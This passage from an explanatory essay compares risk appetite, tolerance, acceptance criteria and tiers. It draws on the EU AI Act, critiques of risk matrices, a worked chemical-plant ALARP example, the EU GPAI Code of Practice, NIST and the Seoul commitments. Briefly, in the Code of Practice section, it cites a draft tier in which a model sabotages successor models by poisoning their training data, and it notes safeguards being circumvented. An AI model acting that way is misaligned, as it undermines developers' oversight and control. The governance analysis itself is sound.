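The EU's AI Act also attaches responses to tiers, but it doesn't define the tiers by an amount of risk. The Act prohibits some practices, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about some others and adds almost no new rules for most systems. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, guidance from the German regulator, presents the categories as levels of risk and notes that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise describe the categories as depending on the risks that systems pose.

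Yet a company can usually classify its system without estimating a probability or a severity. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. A system is also high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act, such as selecting job applicants.

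A program that ranks 20 applicants a year for a village bakery and one that ranks two million a year for large employers would both be high-risk, though the second could do far more damage. The same program can also fall into different categories depending on how its provider sells it. A program that summarises documents might face few duties as a general office tool and many more if the provider markets it for sorting job applications. According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid those extra duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere.

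In the Oxford scheme, an unchanged system can also move to another tier if someone discovers a new way to get round its safeguards, because harm then becomes more likely. Caputo and colleagues would have the developer reassess the system when this happens.

The Act comes closest to a risk threshold in an exception for systems that are on the list of uses but do not pose a "significant risk of harm". But the conditions for this exception also concern what the system is for. It may apply, for instance, if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment, but it never applies if the system profiles people.

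Koessler and colleagues therefore deny that the boundaries between the Act's categories are risk thresholds, although Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) had called them that. Novelli and colleagues also criticise the Act for lacking a clear method of assessing risk in concrete situations. Koessler and colleagues' narrower usage is preferable because readers will expect a "threshold" to be an amount of risk that a system could exceed.

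The prohibited category is an acceptance criterion. Like Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine, it rules out an activity without setting a figure. The high-risk category determines which companies have to meet an acceptance criterion, but is not one itself. A company may sell a high-risk system if it fulfils the duties for that category. One of these duties is the acceptance criterion, which requires the company to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable.

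Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 keep this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in full. They prohibit AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also prohibit selling a system meant for another purpose if it can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. This second rule is closer to a risk assessment because it depends on what the system can do and how well its safeguards work, but it sets no probability. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

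Categories based on use are practical because the provider of a hiring program can find the program's category by reading a list, before anyone knows how often it treats people unfairly. But a fairly harmless system can face heavy duties while a dangerous one avoids them because its use is not on the list. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it every year, which should correct some omissions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has separate tiers for systemic risks.

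### What tiers lose

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) sets out the main problems with tiers based on likelihood and severity. It finds that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

Very unequal risks can share a tier. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that if each band of likelihood and severity covers a factor of ten, risks within one cell of a risk matrix can differ by a factor of 100. A tier made up of several cells can cover an even wider range.

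A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the 10-pound spill would get a higher severity rating, making it a high risk and the one-ounce spill a medium risk. Yet the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other leak.

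This reversal may be reasonable, because ten pounds of fuel spilled at once might kill the fish in a stream that could cope with an ounce at a time. Cox's comparison multiplies frequency by severity, but a regulator who is stricter about large accidents need not do so. That regulator should then choose the bands to reflect the stricter treatment. In the fuel example, the order instead results from a top frequency band so wide that it includes both one spill a week and 840.

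Cox's most severe criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a matrix of four cells. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A hazard is a low risk if it is below the cut-off on both scales and a medium risk if it is above on only one. Suppose that every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is a low risk, and the product of the two is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is a medium risk, but its product is only 0.035. Every medium risk has a product below 0.125, and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125. Tossing a coin to decide which of two such hazards was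 worse would therefore work better than using the matrix.

These reversals happen because the designer divides frequency and severity into bands before combining them. If an analyst multiplies the two and then sorts the results into tiers, a smaller product can never end up in a higher tier, although unequal risks can still share one. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a Canadian scheme for drinking water that uses numerical scores in roughly this way.

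The problem is particularly relevant to acceptance criteria. Under Cox's minimum test for a matrix, every risk in the top category should be greater than every risk in the bottom category. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a matrix with only two categories cannot pass. Lines of equal risk curve diagonally across the grid, while cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Wherever an "accept" cell shares an edge with a "reject" cell, a curve crosses that edge, so some risks on the "accept" side are larger than some on the "reject" side.

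A company might reject a project only if its probability and severity of harm are both above 0.5. It would then reject a project that scores 0.55 on each but accept one that scores 0.45 and 0.95, even though the second has a higher product (about 0.43, compared with about 0.30). A matrix therefore needs at least one intermediate tier, where someone examines the risk more closely before deciding.

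Attaching responses to tiers also gives people a reason to rate a risk in a lower tier. Krisper describes a system for rating car hazards in which moving a borderline case from the strictest level to the next one down can halve the development work. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates that attract less scrutiny. An analyst can also split one accident into several, each of which appears less likely.

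Tiers for individual systems don't limit the total risk either. Suppose an AI system is acceptable if it has less than a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster. If 20 systems each have a 0.9% chance and the chances are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least one will cause a disaster that year. Caputo and colleagues raise the same concern, since society bears the combined risk from all the companies. They hope standard tiers will make it easier for governments to see the overall level of risk.

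### Coarse tiers and poor estimates

Krisper concludes that people should avoid risk matrices altogether and use fully quantitative methods, which represent uncertainty as a range or a probability distribution. Cox instead recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, the pattern Cox had warned about. The risks in the "low" tier differed by a factor of 1,000, but all were smaller than every risk in the "medium" tier. The researchers found a lower-tier risk that exceeded a higher-tier one only after adding artificial cases based on a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The study covered one small set of hazards and no high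 risks, so it shows that matrices can work tolerably well but not that they usually do.

The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends matrices for roughly sorting risks early on to find those that need detailed analysis, but not for checking whether a system meets a numerical target. It also considers matrices easy for non-specialists to understand. However, in two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that matrices did not always convey the same information better than plain text.

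Coarse tiers are most useful when the range of uncertainty falls within one tier. If experts can say only that the chance of an accident is between 2% and 8%, a tier covering 1% to 10% describes their knowledge better than a figure of 4.7%. But if their estimates range from 0.05% to 5% and the cut-offs are 0.1% and 1%, the accident could belong in any of three tiers.

Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers so that measurement error doesn't put a system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less reliable and where the risk is more severe. If the cut-off is 1% and estimates may be too low by a factor of five, a developer would put any system with an estimated risk above 0.2% in the higher tier. More reliable measurements could later justify a smaller buffer and move an unchanged system down a tier.

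## When do the four terms give the same verdict, and when do they come apart?

Suppose a company is choosing a design for a chemical plant that will expose 100 neighbours to some risk of death. The plant is invented, but two of the figures below are HSE's real limits for the public. The company has set four rules, all based on one neighbour's chance of dying because of the plant in a year:

- Its risk appetite is 1 in 50,000.
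- Its risk tolerance is 1 in 10,000.
- It divides risks into three tiers, with cut-offs at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000.
- Its acceptance criteria allow any risk in the lowest tier and none in the highest. They allow a risk in the middle tier only if it is ALARP, meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Here, appetite means the most risk the company wants to take, and tolerance means the most it would put up with, although other writers define the pair differently. The company has four designs to choose from:

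| Design | Annual risk to each neighbour | Within appetite? | Within tolerance? | Tier | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 10 million | Yes | Yes | Lowest | Yes |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Yes | Middle | Only if ALARP |
| C | 5 in 100,000 | No | Yes | Middle | Only if ALARP |
| D | 2 in 10,000 | No | No | Highest | No |

All four rules favour design A and count against design D. Design C exceeds the company's appetite but is within its tolerance, and whether the company may accept it depends on the cost of making it safer.

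### How cost changes the verdict

Suppose extra equipment would reduce the risk from design C to 1 in 100,000, the same as design B. The plant will run for 25 years, so the number of deaths the equipment would prevent, on average, is:

100 neighbours × (5 − 1) in 100,000 × 25 years = 0.1 deaths

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the equipment is worth £0.2 million. If it costs £0.15 million, the company must install it before accepting the risk. If it costs £5 million, 25 times its benefit, the company may accept design C without it, as long as no cheaper precaution is reasonably practicable.

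The £0.15 million equipment would still be compulsory if preventing a death were given a lower value. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, which would reduce the equipment's benefit to about £134,000. The cost would then exceed the benefit slightly, but not grossly. The checklist also allows companies to discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year. This would reduce the original £200,000 benefit to about £166,000, still more than the equipment costs.

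The answer is less clear for equipment that costs £0.5 million, or 2.5 times its benefit. HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, but some of its inspectors start from rules of thumb. Under these, a company would have to spend up to twice the benefit to reduce a low risk to the public, and up to ten times the benefit to reduce a high one. So the £0.5 million equipment is compulsory only if design C counts as fairly high-risk. It probably does, since its risk is half the limit for the public, but two competent engineers who agree on the risk and the tier could still disagree about this.

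If the only available precaution costs £5 million, the company's criteria allow design C even though the risk exceeds its appetite. The company then has to decide whether its appetite is a binding limit or only a preference.

A design can also be within the company's risk appetite and fail its acceptance criteria. Suppose a £10,000 valve would halve the risk from design B. Over 25 years the valve would prevent 0.0125 deaths on average, a benefit valued at £25,000. Because the valve costs less than that, the company cannot accept design B without it, even though the design's risk is half the company's appetite.

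HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis justify an intolerable risk, so if the cheapest way to bring design D's risk below 1 in 10,000 costs £50 million, the company must pay it or choose another design.

### When one number is enough

Now suppose the company replaces all its limits with a single figure, 1 in 50,000. That figure is both the most risk it wants and the most it would put up with. Its acceptance criterion is to allow any design at or below the figure and reject the rest. It has two tiers, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Designs A and B now pass and designs C and D fail, whichever term the company uses.

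The terms give the same verdict here because the example meets four conditions:

1. One decision-maker sets all the limits.
2. Everyone measures harm in the same way, as one neighbour's annual chance of death.
3. There is only one cut-off.
4. Nobody weighs costs or benefits separately when judging a design.

The example also assumes that less risk is never worse. This is obvious for deaths, but a bank's directors may think their staff are lending too cautiously. Their appetite would then have both a lower and an upper limit, which they could not express as a single number.

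Dutch law comes close to meeting the four conditions. Ale, Hartford and Slater, in *Living with legacy risk*, explain that the law forbids housing wherever an industrial site would give a person who was always there a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000,000. An official can apply this limit without asking how much a safer plant would cost.

### An attitude, an amount, a rule and a partition

Even when one number is enough, the four terms refer to different kinds of thing. Under ISO's definitions, tolerance is an attitude and appetite is an amount. An acceptance criterion is a rule, and a set of tiers is a division of a range into parts without gaps or overlaps.

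| Term | Kind of thing | In the simplified example | How to find the figure from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Attitude | The company is ready to bear a risk of up to 1 in 50,000 | Find the largest risk the company would bear |
| Risk appetite | Amount | 1 in 50,000 | Read it directly |
| Risk acceptance criterion | Rule | Accept a design if its risk is no more than 1 in 50,000, and otherwise reject it | Find the largest risk the rule allows |
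| Risk tiers | Partition | Risks up to 1 in 50,000, and risks above it | Find the boundary between the tiers |

Anyone who knows one of these can work out the others, given the four conditions. If the tiers have no names, knowing that the company prefers less risk also helps.

A reader can infer from the figure only how ready the company is to take a risk, not its reasons. Even in the simplified example, the reader can't infer appetite in Hillson's sense, which is an inner tendency.

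Two terms can mean different things even when you can work out one from the other. A circle's radius determines its area, and the area determines the radius, but "radius" and "area" have different meanings. Similarly, a rule differs from an amount because a company can break a rule but not an amount. A rule also differs from the directors' attitude to risk. If the directors become more cautious while the written rule stays the same, an inspector who infers their attitude from the rule will be wrong.

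The inference also fails if the rule does not refer to an amount of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each capability threshold in one developer's framework as an "implicit risk tolerance". One threshold is reached when a model can help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This wording gives neither a probability nor an amount of damage, so nobody can calculate from it how much risk the developer would take. The paper therefore still calls for the developer to state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

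### What happens when a condition fails

If a regulator sets the acceptance criterion, it can prohibit a risk that a company is willing to take. Suppose the 100 neighbours live in houses beside the plant and the risks in the example apply to someone who is always at home. The Dutch limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would then allow only design A, so design B would be illegal even though it is within the company's appetite.

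A second cut-off can separate appetite from tolerance even if the company makes every decision itself. If it wants no more than 1 in 50,000 but would put up with 1 in 10,000, design C is between the two. The company now has three tiers and needs a rule for the middle one. Koessler and colleagues point out that, in theory, any kind of acceptance criterion could apply there. The company might accept design C if it is ALARP, if it uses the best available technology, or if all 100 neighbours consent. The tiers would be the same under each of these rules, so knowing the tiers isn't enough to know the rule.

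When harm is measured in two ways, a single number can no longer express the limit. Suppose the whole risk from design A comes from one possible accident that would kill all 100 neighbours at once. Ale and colleagues give a separate Dutch limit for such accidents. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people may not exceed 0.001 divided by N², which for 100 deaths is 1 in 10 million. Design A's accident has a yearly frequency of 5 in 10 million, which is five times that limit, although each neighbour's risk is only half the limit for individuals. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents on this scale is much more lenient. Even design D would not exceed it, though its risk to each neighbour would still be too high.

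The company therefore needs to know whether a design must meet both limits. It also needs to decide whose deaths and which injuries to count. In the HSE checklist's example, an explosion that kills 20 people also injures 340, and preventing the injuries accounts for 28% of the benefit of eliminating the risk. *HSE's HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that if a precaution transfers risk to other people, the company should subtract the added risk from the benefit. For example, if the £0.15 million equipment prevents 0.1 deaths among the neighbours but causes 0.04 among maintenance workers, its net benefit is £0.12 million. The company's appetite for risk to neighbours does not cover the risk to workers.

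When a decision-maker weighs benefits against risk, the amount of risk it accepts can change while its attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose a town council will approve a plant only if it brings the town at least £10 million in benefits for each expected death. Design C would cause an average of 0.005 deaths a year, so the council would approve it if it brought in £50,000 a year. If the plant brought in only £20,000 a year, the highest risk the council would approve under the same rule would fall by 60%, from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000.

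Costs can affect the choice of limit even where the law sets a fixed one. Ale and colleagues give the example of the Dutch province of Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes. To meet the industrial limit of 1 in 1,000,000, the government would have had to demolish and rebuild existing houses. It considered this too intrusive and expensive, so it applied the flood limit of 1 in 100,000 instead. The government therefore considered costs when it chose the limit, although an official checking a house against that limit need not consider them.

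### The best case for synonymy

Someone who thinks the terms are synonymous can reply that these complications only make the limit on acceptable risk harder to calculate. Once the costs, benefits and types of harm are known, there is some highest risk that a given decision-maker would accept. If appetite, tolerance and the acceptance criterion all refer to that level of risk, and the tiers divide there, the four terms will always give the same verdict. Marks makes part of this argument when he treats appetite and tolerance as kinds of criteria.

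This reply works for design C, but only because the number already depends on the rule. The company's appetite would be at least 5 in 100,000 if the only available precaution cost £5 million, and lower if a suitable one cost £0.15 million. The company would have to list the precautions and apply the ALARP test before it knew its appetite. The appetite would then be a result of the criterion, so it could not help anyone choose the criterion. The reply also fails for criteria that set no maximum amount of risk.

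Treating the terms as synonyms would also make it harder to criticise a bad rule. Suppose the company's directors decide that design C, which their criteria allow, carries more risk than they want. They can say that the criteria allow more risk than the company's appetite, and change the criteria. If "appetite" meant whatever the criteria allowed, that criticism would be a contradiction.

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) provides better evidence that the distinctions matter little in practice. Ale compares how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major industrial hazards and finds that criteria with the same numbers do not necessarily mean the same thing in the two countries. The Dutch legal limit for housing near industry is 1 in 1,000,000, while in Britain that is the level below which HSE usually stops pressing for improvements. Yet Ale also finds that land use and levels of risk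 ended up very similar in both countries.

Two different rules can therefore lead to much the same result across a country but to different decisions about a particular plant. They would differ on design B, which could be tolerable beside British houses but not beside Dutch ones. A company that planned its site using the number alone could choose the wrong design.

### The best case against it

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that people choose between courses of action, each with benefits as well as risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, then postpone the journey home until well after the bars have closed. No single level of risk explains both choices, and Fischhoff suggests that it might be best to avoid the term "acceptable level of risk". Köhler and Høj, in *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria*,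 similarly treat acceptance as a decision among alternatives.

If this is right, appetite, tolerance and tiers that refer only to amounts of risk cannot replace an acceptance criterion. Design C might be a sensible choice if the only alternative were design D, but a very poor one if design A cost the same. Design C's risk and tier would be identical in both cases.

Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts a worker who chooses a cheap house near a plant's gate with a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant opened. The company's risk appetite is the same for both, and both might face a risk of 5 in 100,000 from design C. But the worker gets lower rent and a short commute in return, while the child may get nothing.

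Fischhoff acknowledges that nobody could interview everyone about every technology, so regulators would have to rely on general evidence about the trade-offs people accept. He also recognises that regulators want a fixed level because it gives operators a clear target and lets technical staff check compliance without making a new ethical decision each time.

Fischhoff's argument is about how people ought to decide, so it does not rule out cases where all four terms give the same verdict. A company that uses one cut-off and ignores benefits will reach the same verdict under each term, even if the policy is unwise. But if he is right, decision-makers have good reason to consider benefits and alternatives, and when they do, the terms will often give different verdicts.

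Ale and colleagues defend fixed limits because they let companies and residents know what the law allows. They also conclude that meaningful limits are possible only for defined categories of activity, such as major hazard industries. A single figure is easier to justify within such a category because the benefits and alternatives are likely to vary less between sites.

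## Which terms do AI laws, codes and standards use?

The company in the chemical plant example wrote its own rules, and its verdicts changed when a regulator's limit applied instead. AI developers also write most of their own limits, because the main AI laws, codes and standards rarely set a level of risk. These documents use different terms. The EU's texts refer mostly to acceptable risk, while American guidance refers to risk tolerance. Companies at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds. A British toolkit uses both "appetite" and "tolerance".

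### Acceptance criteria and tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which arise specifically from those models' capabilities and could cause widespread damage, for example to public health or security. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to meet this duty. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues devote the fourth of ten commitments to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

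Commitment 4 requires a company that signs the Code to specify its "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to determine whether the risks from its model are acceptable. The company must then decide on that basis whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. The glossary defines the criteria as whatever a company uses to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It has no entry for risk appetite, risk tolerance or risk threshold.

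In the Code's glossary, systemic risk tiers "are a type of systemic risk acceptance criteria". The Code therefore allows criteria that are not tiers. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for the systemic risks that the Code specifies. For any other systemic risk it identifies, a company may use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable. For example, a company that finds no useful way to rank its model's risk to public mental health by capability might instead require a review by independent clinicians before release.

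Tiers have to be measurable, and the company must define them by what a model can do. It may also take account of the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. Suppose a company has three tiers for cyberattacks:

1. The model can help a beginner exploit known software flaws.
2. The model can find new flaws in widely used software.
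3. The model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

A model that finds new flaws but cannot break into the network has reached the second tier. If a later model reaches the third, the company will have to define a fourth. It must also forecast when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached.

A model's tier does not by itself determine whether the company may release it. Measure 4.1 therefore also requires the company to describe and justify how it will use its tiers to decide what is acceptable, and to describe the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier. For example, the company might release a second-tier model only if the model refuses to write attack code and would be very hard to steal. Calling a tier a criterion is thus shorthand for the tier together with the rule for using it.

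The glossary describes a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", which does not fit well with a definition based on capabilities, since these are only a proxy for risk. The Code partly makes up for this with a separate measure that requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words such as "moderate" or in figures. The company must take this estimate into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can choose how much weight to give it.

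Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must act before proceeding, which may mean withholding the model, restricting access or recalling a model already on sale. It then adds safeguards and repeats the whole assessment. The company must judge each systemic risk and the model's overall systemic risk, so risks that are acceptable separately could be unacceptable together.

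### The safety margin

When a company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin in case the model is more dangerous than the tests suggest. Samwald and colleagues list several reasons why it might be: testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), the model may become more capable after the assessment, and people may find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose the company uses a test with 100 tasks and places a model in the third tier if it can complete 60 of them. Scores on earlier tests of this kind have been up to 10 tasks too low, and the company expects better tools to help the model complete up to 8 more after release. It should therefore place any model that completes 42 tasks in the third tier. It could make a similar allowance for its safeguards. If a filter stopped 99% of harmful requests in testing, the company could assume that it will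 stop only 90% in use, and plan for ten times as many harmful requests to get through.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. The margin is also hard to judge without knowing the tier. A company that puts the third tier at 60 tasks with a margin of 18 will act at the same score, 42, as one that puts it at 45 tasks with a margin of 3. Companies must give details of their margins to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They need only publish a summary of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

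This margin serves the same purpose as the buffer that Caputo and colleagues recommend for risk tiers. Their buffer applies to an estimate of risk, whereas a company following the Code will often apply its margin to a test score.

### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, tied tiers more closely to judgements about acceptable risk than the final Code does. It required companies to define at least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each of the main types of systemic risk, meaning a level at which they considered the risk unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards. The final text instead requires a tier that the model has not reached, which might be unacceptable or might only call for stronger safeguards.

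The draft gave two examples of an "unacceptable" tier, only one of which was an absolute limit. In the first, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company could let its model reach this tier only if it already had very strong protection against theft, which Oliver and colleagues noted did not yet exist. In the second, a model sabotages the development of later models by poisoning their training data. No model should reach this tier, whatever protection the company has.

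The draft also gave companies more choice, letting them define tiers by capabilities, harmful outcomes, scenarios, expected harm or numerical estimates of risk. A tier could therefore have been a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense, such as a 1% chance of €1 billion in damage. The final text requires companies to define each tier by capabilities, though they can add such a figure. This makes tiers easier to test, since a company can measure a model's skill at hacking more reliably than the damage hackers will do with it.

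Two other changes affect how well outsiders can compare companies. The second draft required tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third draft dropped this requirement because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers in different ways, so one company's third tier may be equivalent to another's second. The third draft still required acceptance criteria to follow best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or guidance from the AI Office, where these existed. Measure 4.1 in the final text does not require this, so the company's own justification matters more.

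The third draft also partly reflected the British distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk. After a company found a risk acceptable, it still had to consider whether the remaining risk warranted further safeguards, which resembles the ALARP duty in HSE's middle region. Measure 4.2 of the final text omits this step, and the purpose of safeguards is now to make the risks acceptable. The Code often expects companies to use state-of-the-art measures, which gives them a reason to go further, but this standard applies to their methods and does not require them to keep lowering the risk.

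The drafters, Oliver and colleagues, renamed the "risk evaluation" step "systemic risk acceptance determination" because the original term was confusing. In ISO's vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing a risk with the criteria, but AI developers generally use "evaluation" for a test of a model. The new name is clumsy, but it makes clear to developers that running the tests does not complete the step.

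### Who decides under the Code

The company chooses its own criteria and tiers. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of approving it. It must also submit a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore examine the company's reasoning, but it has not set a level of risk for the company to meet.

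In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act. They wrote the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties concerning systemic risk. A company that does not sign still has those duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

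### Acceptable residual risk in the AI Act

High-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, come under different rules. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires their providers to take measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable". Unlike the Code, this requirement is legally binding, although it does not apply yet. It gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not make clear who decides what is acceptable.

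The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228; CEN and CENELEC, 2026) requires the provider to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and leaves that judgement to the provider. The provider needs criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and its management needs a policy for setting them.

The draft treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms, and its definition follows Guide 51 in referring to "the current values of society". The British distinction between the two words will therefore not apply for the many companies that will use this standard.

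A definition based on society's values is in some tension with a process in which the provider writes the criteria. The maker of a hiring program might decide that it is acceptable for the program to reject 2% of qualified applicants because of their age. Its customers may agree, but the applicants are the ones who lose the jobs. The draft describes consulting stakeholders, including those affected, as useful when a provider defines its criteria. Charities, legal representatives or independent experts can speak for people the provider cannot easily reach. Consultation should make a self-serving criterion harder to defend, though the provider still makes the decision.

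The draft excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations", which is the subject of ISO's general vocabulary. A provider's appetite for its own losses, such as the cost of lawsuits, therefore does not affect whether the risk to applicants is acceptable.

Acceptable risk is harder to express as a number for fundamental rights. The draft counts an interference with a right as harm even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out, as when someone reads their private information without consent. It separates qualified rights, which the law lets others interfere with under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever infringe. A criterion for a qualified right could refer to those legal conditions. A criterion for an absolute right is harder to write, because a provider can hardly call a 0.1% chance of infringing it acceptable but also cannot prove that the chance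 is zero. The draft includes an annex on setting criteria for rights, and a provider will probably need legal advice as well as probability estimates.

The draft went out to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and its wording can still change before publication, which its catalogue entry dates to 30 March 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers would not have to use the standard, but most would have a strong reason to.

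### Risk tolerance in the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) adapts ISO's definition of risk tolerance but leaves out the condition that the risk is what remains after safety measures. An organisation could therefore apply its tolerance to a system either before or after adding safeguards. A chatbot that often gives dangerous medical advice might exceed the tolerance before its maker installs a filter but fall within it afterwards.

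NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says tolerance depends heavily on the context and the use, and will change as AI systems and social norms change. In its view, organisations should follow any existing rules for their sector and define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. NIST also accepts that organisations' tolerances may differ because of their priorities and resources. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, is stricter about resources and does not let an operator run a higher risk on the grounds that it has less money.

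NIST declines to set a risk tolerance, but it says developers should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" until they can manage the risk. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and the presence of catastrophic risks. Even an organisation with a very high tolerance would therefore have reason to stop. But "catastrophic risks are present" could describe a 10% chance of disaster or a one-in-a-billion chance, so the instruction is clear only in extreme cases.

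NIST uses "tolerance" for an organisation's readiness to bear risk and "unacceptable" for a level of risk at which development and deployment should stop. It does not explain how the two are related. The most natural reading is that an organisation may set its tolerance only below the unacceptable level. The revised framework that NIST is preparing would be a good place to make this explicit.

### Intolerable risk in the Seoul commitments

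At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for risks "deemed intolerable" and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to a UK government press release. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

According to the law firm Freshfields, each company decides for itself the thresholds at which it would consider the risks intolerable. The companies agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but this does not give a government a veto. A company that breaks one of these public commitments may damage its reputation without breaking a law.

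"Threshold" could mean two things in these promises. It could be the point at which a model would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. A model that can guide a novice through making a toxin might be at that point, and the company would have to add safeguards before releasing it. It could also be a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The promise to keep risks below the thresholds makes more sense on this second reading, because a filter that blocks questions about toxins can reduce the risk without removing the model's knowledge. A company that uses a capability as its threshold therefore also needs to state how much residual risk it will allow once a model has that capability.

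Governments used similar language at the end of the summit, when 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds" for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This work would include agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would call such a limit a capability threshold.

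A company that promises only to keep risks below an intolerable level also doesn't say how much effort it will make to reduce the risks that are already below it. HSE settles that question with the ALARP rule.

### Appetite and tolerance in the British toolkit

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is for government departments that buy, build or use AI. It comes closest to the corporate tradition because it describes a risk as a possible event that affects an organisation's objectives, and encourages departments to take "a good risk in pursuit of benefit".

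Senior leaders set "risk appetite and tolerance levels", but the main guidance defines neither term. Before planning safeguards, staff compare each risk with the department's appetite, which its board should ideally have approved. Safeguards should then bring the risk within "risk appetite or tolerance limits". Staff may accept a risk without further action if it is within the department's tolerance.

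These instructions are consistent if appetite and tolerance are the same amount. If tolerance is higher, as the Institute of Risk Management expects, the instructions conflict for some risks. Suppose a department has an appetite for a 5% chance of a serious data leak and a tolerance of 10%. A project with an 8% chance exceeds the appetite, so staff would start planning safeguards. But it is also within the tolerance, so they could accept it and do nothing. The department would need its own rule for risks between the two figures.

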